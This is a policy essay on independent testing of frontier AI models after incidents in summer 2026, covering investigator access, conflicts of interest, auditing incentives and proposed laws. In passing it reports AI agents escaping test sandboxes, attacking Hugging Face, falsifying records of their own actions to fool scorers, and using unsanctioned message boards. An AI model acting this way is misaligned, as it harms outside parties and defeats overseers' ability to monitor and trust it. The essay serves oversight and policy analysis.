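- the time between each serious alert and the end of the run
- the name of the person on duty who could stop the evaluation without asking anyone else
- the number of warnings that reviewers dismissed and later found to be correct

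Such records might have drawn earlier attention to AISI's open internet access, OpenAI's slow responses and the warnings that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed.

Any of these requests can become a formality. The person filling in the checklist often wants the evaluation to start, and ticking a box marked "network verified" takes only a moment. Last week's answer will usually still be correct, so copying it rarely causes trouble. A manager who counts completed checklists can't tell from the count whether anyone checked the network.

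It is more useful to count how often a check has delayed or changed an evaluation. If 200 checks in a row have found nothing, the environments may be excellent or the checks may be worthless. A manager can find out which by secretly introducing harmless faults, such as an open connection to a server the company owns, and seeing whether staff notice. This takes more than a few trials, because staff who found all of 10 planted faults could still be missing about a quarter of the faults of that kind.

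## Who pays outside testers, and who sets their terms?

Often only the developer can supply the network logs, transcripts and records of alerts that an outside tester asks for. The developer also decides how early testers get a model, which questions they may investigate and what they may publish. The developer can therefore influence a report without asking anyone to write something false.

Money is the most familiar influence. Suppose a testing firm expects $2 million in profit from one developer over the next few years, and a critical public report would cut its chance of keeping that work from 90% to 60%. Publishing the report would cost the firm an average of

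0.3 × $2 million = $600,000.

The firm's managers can work this out without any threat from the developer. A developer may welcome private criticism, because it can then fix the faults, and object only when the firm publishes it. So the hope of repeat business probably affects what the firm publishes more than what it tells its client.

METR avoids this problem by relying mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free computing from developers. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits at OpenAI that summer, less than 1% of that sum, so it could have afforded to pay for them. But only OpenAI could supply the transcripts of its unreleased model.

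### Six days at OpenAI

METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated the Hugging Face attack with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and spent six days in total at its offices. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits.

OpenAI chose the dates to cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the team to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, since many of the tasks were impossible, but the answer could also shift some of the blame to the benchmark's designers.

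The team could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered the staff's decision to let the evaluation continue. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

METR and Redwood published a summary the day after the report, noting that agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Both were out of scope. These events probably matter more for judging OpenAI than the week the team studied, because staff could have acted on what they saw in May, and the later compromise tested the company's response.

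Important data also came late. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI later added about 200. The full record of the message board, about 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last planned day. In its first draft, the team warned that it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August, the team proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After a second visit, the team warned in its next draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated this analysis on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. On 15 August, at the start of the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the team already had.

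The extra time changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions. A report based on the two days originally planned could have omitted this even if every sentence in it were accurate. Even after six days, the team lacked the time to use much of the analysis from three of its twelve searches, and it could not check some details after leaving the building.

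OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It cut details of how the research model was trained and used, and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text. The company commented on three drafts, and the team changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

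The best evidence of subtle influence is a footnote in the report. The investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They admit that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. This influence didn't require a request from OpenAI. Readers can't judge how much it mattered because they can't tell which passages would have been different.

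However, OpenAI did a lot to help. It invited the team back twice and raised their rate limit on its model tenfold. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. Its own analysis confirmed that the first transcripts were badly incomplete, and it then supplied better ones, which a company trying to hide the facts would have had little reason to do. The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent", but they were hoping for more invitations when they wrote this, so their praise is weaker evidence of OpenAI's good faith than the extra data.

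The team's freedom to describe gaps in its evidence may have helped it get that data. If the team had reported that it lacked most of the transcripts, its report would have done little to reassure the public, so OpenAI had a reason to provide them.

OpenAI also gave METR access again. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. The August report evidently did not end the relationship, though a harsher one might have.

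### The investigation METR had proposed

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log serious misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers lead the investigations into the worst cases, or at least review them in depth. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

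The table compares the proposal with what the team had at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | The team could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attack |
| Get complete transcripts | About 1,300 by the third visit, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
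| Find out whether the agents would have done worse things in other conditions | Out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs address the cause | Out of scope |

OpenAI's caution partly caused the first gap. After the attack, the company had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it told the team that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. This makes another attack less likely, but it prevents anyone from reproducing the behaviour under controlled conditions. A developer could address both concerns by keeping a copy for investigators to run on isolated machines, with the developer's security staff present.

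METR's proposal would fill most of the gaps in the table, but it is mainly about the models' motives and training. An investigator could follow it closely and still not learn why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue. To find that out, the investigator would need internal messages, alert records and interviews with managers.

Developers are likely to resist sharing these records more than transcripts, because people suing the company could use the records in court. US aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, so companies have less to fear from the board's conclusions. A similar rule for AI incidents could encourage openness, but it would make it harder for victims to use an investigator's findings.

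### Who controls publication

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A report on an unreleased model could reveal a training method to rivals or a weakness to attackers. Testers can also leak information by accident or be hacked. In 2026, for example, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

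To protect what developers share, METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it also limits how many colleagues can check the work, so more mistakes may reach the final report.

Sato, a METR staff member, says the redactions to METR's evaluation of GPT-5 included longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist METR had relied on, but did not affect the evaluation's conclusions or tone. He considers this kind of review by a developer reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. But readers who take the document for an audit will expect more independence than the terms of the evaluation provide.

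METR has also reviewed developers' cuts to their own reports. METR (2025) saw the evidence Anthropic had removed from a public report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. In a later review, METR (2026) saw the full report and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. Such reviews let an outsider confirm that the redacted parts don't contradict the published ones.

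In October 2026, Anthropic offered METR more freedom. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and many of the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may describe the cuts in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified.

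The written terms were less restrictive than those of an assessment that METR published three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

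This may have been a good reason, and METR could at least warn readers about what was missing. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts can't suggest a better interpretation of evidence they can't see, so they have to rely on METR's judgment. The narrower categories could improve this if Anthropic applies them strictly, but a developer that interprets "architecture" broadly could include many facts about how it trains its models.

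### Ties that money doesn't explain

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would normally be barred from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

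The staffing figures support part of this criticism. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, but if five developers each took in a team of six, as Anthropic has, they would need 30 people. METR would have nobody left for its other research, and a developer that disliked its team would struggle to find an equally experienced replacement.

The social ties are harder to weigh because few people know how to investigate an advanced AI agent, and many of them have worked or studied with people at the leading companies. A strict ban on such ties might leave only investigators who couldn't recognise a misleading answer. METR could instead keep staff away from cases involving close friends, partners or recent employers, and name any remaining ties in the report. Disclosure helps readers assess a conflict of interest, but it doesn't stop friendship from affecting an investigator's judgment.

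Gyges is most convincing on authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and could end the arrangement. Doing so would hurt Anthropic, because it has publicly promised such access and METR could tell people that the access had stopped. That gives METR some protection against being suddenly excluded, but less against slow replies or a gradual loss of useful information.

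Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part, but a team that works on Anthropic's laptops and internal tools depends on Anthropic operationally. Anthropic has also named as an evaluator the consultancy Accenture, which formed a partnership with it in December 2025 to help businesses adopt its Claude models. Accenture could therefore lose other business by upsetting Anthropic, and its evaluation staff would need their own budget and managers to be credible.

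### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to submit pollution audits, and each factory hired its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system:

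- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they had not measured honestly.

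Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Auditing firms that worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the new one. These firms already knew how to produce accurate reports, so the incentives explain the change better than a difference in skill.

Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary between factories). The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Better audits therefore worked partly because the regulator could act on them. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since the first three were introduced together.

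### What AI testing could borrow

**Random assignment** would remove the loss in the invented example at the start of this section, because a developer that can't choose its next tester can't reject one for writing a critical report. But it works only if several testers are qualified and free of serious conflicts of interest. A specialist in biological risks may be a poor choice for a cyber test, and an unqualified tester could build a dangerous environment. An independent body could list the qualified testers for each subject, exclude any with a serious conflict of interest, and choose at random from the rest.

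Pooled funding is easier to introduce. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and an independent board could hire the testers. The fund would also need to pay for computing, because a tester that relies on free credits still depends on the developer's goodwill. METR is funded by donations, so its income doesn't come from the companies it assesses, but donors can lose interest or prefer a more fashionable subject. Fixed contributions would be steadier if developers couldn't withdraw their money after a bad report.

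But neither change would give testers access. An auditor in Gujarat could measure the smoke from a chimney with their own equipment, but an AI tester needs the developer to supply the model, switch off its filters and explain how it collected the data. A developer that no longer controlled payment could still limit a tester to three days and a slow connection. The fund would therefore need to agree access and a minimum testing time with the developer before anyone chose the tester.

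Repeat checks may be the most useful feature for test environments. A second team could try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine, or search a random sample of transcripts that the first team had already reviewed. These checks often wouldn't require access to the model, so the developer would have less to keep secret. Repeating a whole evaluation would be harder, because developers replace models quickly and an agent's behaviour varies between runs. The second team would need the exact model version and enough runs to tell whether a different result came from a mistake or from chance.

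Paying testers for accuracy would also need care. The technicians in Gujarat could compare an auditor's reading with their own measurement, but nobody knows an AI model's true ability. A fund could reward testers for finding faults that it had planted in an environment. It should not pay them for finding dangerous abilities, because that would encourage alarming reports, just as repeat business can encourage reassuring ones.

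The experiment also dealt with a different problem from the one behind the incidents of summer 2026. Many of Gujarat's auditors were reporting false readings. There's no evidence that Irregular or AISI invented results, and their main failures were an unnoticed connection and an outdated decision. Random assignment and pooled payment would probably not have prevented either failure. Repeat checks could have exposed the connection, and staff might have been more careful if they had known that someone would inspect their work.

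### Minimum terms and levels of assurance

Testers could also protect themselves by agreeing on minimum terms and refusing work that doesn't meet them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testing organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard makes it easier to turn down bad terms, because a developer can't go to a more compliant member instead. How well this works depends on how many good testers join. A commercial firm outside the group could still accept the job, and a member might accept weak terms if the alternative were no outside investigation.

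METR and Redwood faced roughly this choice in August. They could have refused to continue without the broader data, but the public might then have had only OpenAI's account. They continued and described what data was missing. That was probably the right decision for a single urgent case, but if testers always accept whatever access they can get, developers have little reason to offer more.

Other proposals grade assessments by how much assurance they provide. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, published *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), which defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods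 that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The METR and Redwood investigation was probably close to the bottom of this scale. It was short, and OpenAI retrieved all the data and vouched that the transcripts were unredacted. But the team also ran its own check, which showed that the first transcripts were incomplete. A single level can hide such differences, so a report should also list which claims the assessors checked themselves and which they accepted without checking.

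Grades would help readers distinguish between the very different kinds of work now called "independent". But a developer might pay for the cheapest level and advertise that it had passed an audit, without mentioning that the auditors never looked at its test environments. AVERI's higher levels would make this harder, though they need methods that don't yet exist and access that no developer is required to give.

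## Which changes to incentives have been proposed, and would they work?

Developers still decide most of what outside testers can see. Lawmakers, companies and campaigners have proposed ways to change this, and to make careless testing more expensive or careful testing cheaper. A proposal can improve a test environment only if it affects the people who make decisions about it. Three decisions from 2026 make good test cases:

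- OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.
- Anthropic and Irregular left the network of Irregular's test machines unverified.
- AISI kept an internet access policy that it had set for weaker models.

### What California and New York require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, covering four kinds of incident.

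| Incident | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), changes them or steals them | A death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm from an event of the kind that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | A death or injury |
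| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Booth applied the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to every kind of incident, but they come from the definition of a catastrophic risk. A loss of control that injured one person would also count as an incident.

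The rule on deception is the most relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, which isn't known to have injured anyone. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that this doesn't show a higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. Much will depend on how officials interpret such phrases. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will have effects well beyond the state.

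Even a reportable incident could stay secret, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only yearly summaries that don't identify companies. California's first summary is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later.

Both laws were narrowed before they were finalised. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. The final version also dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

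The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. California can fine a developer with revenue above $500 million up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. New York can fine such a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example of a company that skipped its checks, the checks would have cost $30 million more than they saved. Even if every incident led to a $1 million fine, cutting the chance of an incident by 2 percentage points would save an average of only $20,000 in fines.

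The duty to follow a published safety framework may matter more. Large developers have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and the state can fine them for breaking their own rules. If a developer promised in its framework to run a connection check before every cyber test, skipping the check would be a violation. But a developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less.

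The laws only partly cover internal testing. The duty to report incidents applies whether or not the developer has released the model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Neither law defines "internal use", so it's unclear whether an evaluation counts. Giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can do this before publishing the safety report required for release. That report must state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it needn't describe the machines they used.

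### Who can safely report a problem

California protects employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious public danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. The New York law has no section protecting employees who make such reports.

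OpenAI's on-call staff would probably qualify for the new protections, but an engineer who builds test tasks might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. The protections probably don't cover a contractor's employees, because firms like Irregular test frontier models without training them. They also don't cover disclosures to journalists, such as those the two OpenAI employees made about weak monitoring.

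Someone worried about an unverified sandbox would struggle to show that it could cause more than 50 deaths. They would have a stronger case if they reported that the company had broken its own framework. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's directors might have learned this way about the message board that agents were using, but a quarterly report could have come after the attack on Hugging Face.

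### The European code

Most rules for frontier AI concentrate on published safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is unusual because it also covers the resources used for testing. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks signatories to give evaluation teams suitable expertise, staff, time and computing power, and to use independent outside evaluators in many cases.

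This addresses a problem that reporting rules do not. A manager who gave evaluators three days before a launch would have to explain why that was enough. The code's effect will depend on how strictly the EU interprets "adequate" resources. More time would not by itself have led anyone to question Irregular's network settings.

### The bills in Congress

By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The table shows the three main bills on frontier AI in early December, none of which is law. It is based on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

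| Bill | Status | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, which models must meet |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval needed before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

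All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's June draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act would make the biggest change to who decides. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, and they would lose nothing if a launch were delayed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), one sponsor gives the summer's incidents as a reason for the bill.

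Government evaluators might be too cautious, since they would take the blame for a disaster while the company would bear the losses from any delay. They would also need a safe place to test, and AISI's incident happened in a government-built environment.

Staffing could be another weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a similar plan for pre-release checks, warns that such checks can be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry them out. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

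Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to help. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Without that accountability, developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier. To guard against this, the July version of the FRONTIER Act included a yearly government review of whether auditors remained independent, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

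The July version also defined incidents more broadly than the states do. Losing control of a model counted even if nobody was hurt, and developers had 72 hours to report it. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this wording. The June draft would have raised fines to as much as $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A violation that lasted 40 days, about as long as OpenAI took to open a security incident after the first sighting, could cost $40 million.

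Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Framework by Settra's *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). A reliable way to shut down a model would have helped OpenAI in late July, when it overlooked a copy of its research model. It would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the run but advised against doing so. PYMNTS describes a proposal to put the duty to report incidents to the Commerce Department in a separate bill, which might pass more easily. Any of these reporting duties would miss every attack described here if it exempted structured testing, because all the attacks happened during evaluations.

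Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by the end of 2026, most of its measures would not begin until mid-2028, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. The SI Force, a White House body, has moved faster by giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the audits will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old pollution audits.

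### Liability and insurance

Liability would make a developer pay for the harm its tests do to strangers. In the invented example, the checks became worthwhile once the company expected to pay $1.5 billion of the $4 billion that an incident cost other people. If a successful lawsuit recovered the full $4 billion, the victims' chance of winning would have to be at least

1.5 / 4 = 37.5%.

That may be optimistic, because victims can't sue over an attack they don't know about, and some of the summer's victims had noticed nothing. A victim who did notice would still have to trace the attack to a developer and prove the loss. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to tell victims about the attack.

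The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would be especially useful when a developer hires a contractor, since each can otherwise blame the other. New York's law gives victims no new right to sue and lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. If the developer had to compensate victims first and then recover the money from its contractor, it would have a strong reason to ask for proof that the test machines were offline.

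Making only the contractor liable would work less well. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, so it could not pay for a $4 billion loss. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so liability beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful.

Insurance could help by replacing an uncertain future loss with a premium the company pays before the test. Suppose the company would certainly have to pay the $4 billion if an incident happened, and an insurer charges a premium equal to the average loss. The premium is $120 million (3% of $4 billion) without the checks and $40 million (1%) with them, so the company saves $80 million in premiums by spending $50 million on checks.

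This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company did the checks. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless companies the same price, and insured companies have less reason to be careful. An insurer could ask for a log of connection tests, but would find it harder to judge whether an exception to the network rules was still sensible. Insurers also have few past incidents from which to estimate the risk, and some losses may be too large for them to cover.

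Both instruments mainly affect managers when they set budgets and sign contracts. An engineer deciding at night whether to stop a run is unlikely to be thinking about next year's premium.

### Reporting without blame

In the United States, pilots can report safety mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system makes it less risky to admit a mistake, so other people can learn from it before anyone is hurt.

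An AI version could collect reports of near misses from developers and testers, remove the names and quickly circulate the lessons. The states' yearly summaries will come too late and be too general for this purpose. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, but it need not prevent this sharing. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set a precedent by letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

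The events of July 2026 are evidence both for and against this idea. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July led to the discovery of Irregular's open connection, which had affected at least three other companies. But AISI left the internet open during an evaluation that, according to OpenAI, started on 25 July, four days after the disclosure. AISI's staff may have thought that an escape from a closed sandbox had little to do with a test that was deliberately online. A sharing system would be more useful if each recipient had to record which of its own tests a warning might apply to.

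Confidentiality could protect careless companies. The aviation rules partly address this by excluding crimes and accidents, and an AI reporting system could also exclude anyone who hides a known incident. The system should not let a company keep an attack secret from the victims. A tester could share an anonymous account with its competitors while giving the affected organisation the full details.

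### Shared standards

Suppose one contractor charges $100,000 for a cyber test and another charges $80,000 because it skips the network checks. A developer who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper test, and the careful contractor may start skipping checks too. A shared standard would prevent this by requiring both contractors to do the checks.

In August, OpenAI promised to review how it and its testers agree on internet access, isolation, monitoring and when to stop a run. It also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to improve shared practices. Irregular is preparing a white paper on containment, and Anthropic already has rules for its testing partners.

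California's SB 53 could give a voluntary standard legal force. The law requires large developers to explain how they use industry-consensus best practices, and if a developer adopted a standard in its published framework, the state could fine it for failing to comply.

Companies could still write a standard that suits themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argue in a letter to the Senate that the government should set binding safety standards, because companies decide how far voluntary measures go. But regulators may lack the technical knowledge to write detailed network rules, and the rules could soon be out of date. Regulators could instead require a few results, such as proof that a sandbox is offline, and let engineers decide how to achieve them. Companies whose systems a bad test may damage, such as Hugging Face, should also help write the standard.

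### Coordinated pacing

A developer might take more care if it knew its rivals were doing the same. The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for more coordination on the speed of AI development, and Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many employees signed such a letter. The company wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. It distinguishes this from pacing within one company, where managers put safety ahead of speed whatever their rivals do.

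In the invented example, the checks were expensive mainly because they delayed sales. If the company's rivals also had to wait, customers would have fewer alternatives and the company would lose fewer sales. The checks would pay for themselves if this brought their cost below the $20 million they saved.

The racing model described earlier shows why such an agreement needs verification. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2. Each team has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its AI then works one time in five, so its average payoff is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If all five agreed on complete safety, each team's chance of winning would stay the same but its average payoff would rise to 0.2.

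Now suppose one team secretly lowers its safety to 0.6 while the others keep their promise. It is certain to win if its capability is above 0.6, which has a 40% chance. It can also win with a lower capability if its rivals are weak. Its total chance of winning is

0.4 + (1 − 0.4⁵) / 5 ≈ 60%.

Every team gains from the agreement, but a team that broke it alone would gain even more, with its payoff rising to about 0.36. Outsiders would need to inspect training and testing closely enough to detect cheating, and developers may not want to reveal that much.

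An agreement between competitors to slow down could also break antitrust law or protect the leading companies from new rivals. The SAFE AI Act offers a legal route by allowing CAISI to make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers in countries outside the agreement could still carry on, so companies that slowed down might lose their lead.

A company that supports pacing in principle may not support strong rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

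### Could stricter rules backfire?

Penalties can discourage companies from admitting mistakes. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in fines and lost business, while hiding it would cost $60 million if anyone found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the incident would cost $6 million on average, $4 million less than reporting it. A regulator could make reporting cheaper than hiding by cutting the cost of reporting to below $6 million or raising the chance of discovery above one in six.

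SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it punishes a failure to report instead of the incident itself. But a report might reveal that the company had broken its own framework, which is a separate violation. Regulators could offer much lower fines to companies that report promptly and keep the full penalty for those that conceal something.

A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when it has good reason to believe one has happened. Neither law requires developers to search their old transcripts. Requiring developers to search a minimum share of them, with outside checks on how well the search works, would make it harder to avoid reporting this way.

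Heavy rules could also reduce testing. If every test with reduced safeguards required months of paperwork, a developer might run fewer of them and learn less about its models. Requiring the tests before release, as the MONITOR Act's approval system could do, would take away this option, because a company that skipped them could not sell the model.

Outside researchers are harder to protect. A $100,000 compliance bill is small for a large developer but could end a university project. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, but a badly contained university test could harm strangers just as easily as a developer's. Matching the rules to the danger of the test, regardless of who runs it, would be better. A written quiz needs few precautions, while an agent given hacking tasks and no filters needs strong containment.

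### Would the proposals have changed the three decisions?

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each proposal would have helped if it had been in force by early 2026.

| Proposal | Continuing after the 27 June alert | Leaving Irregular's network unverified | Keeping AISI's open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reporting laws | Little, since nobody had been hurt | Little | None, since AISI isn't a developer |
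| Government evaluators inside companies | Some, if they saw the alerts | Little, unless they also inspected contractors | None |
| Liability and insurance | Some, through stricter company rules | A lot, if the developer had to pay | Little |
| Blame-free sharing | Some | Some, if an earlier case had come to light | Some, if staff had to respond to warnings |
| Shared standards | A lot, with a rule to pause by default | A lot | A lot, if old permissions expired |
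| Coordinated pacing | Unclear | Little | Little |

On 27 June, the on-call staff had to decide quickly what to do about an alert they may have considered routine. The threat of a fine or lawsuit would have affected their decision only if managers had already turned it into clear instructions. A government evaluator who could see the alert might have asked more questions, but might also have accepted that network scanning was normal in a hacking test. Pacing would have helped only if competition influenced the advice, and there's no direct evidence that it did.

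Irregular's internet connection would have been the easiest fault to prevent, because checking whether a machine is online takes little effort and gives a clear answer. A higher penalty alone might have achieved little, since both companies believed the machines were offline. A contract or insurance policy that required a dated connection log would have worked better, because someone would have had to run the check even if they were sure of the result.

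AISI's policy is the hardest case for proposals based on money, because the institute doesn't sell models and the American bills are aimed at developers. An ordinary check would only have confirmed the open connection, which staff already knew about. A shared standard could make every exception to the network rules expire after a few months, or as soon as a much more capable model arrives. Under that rule, AISI's open access would have ended before the institute tested Mythos 5, unless someone had made a new case for keeping it.
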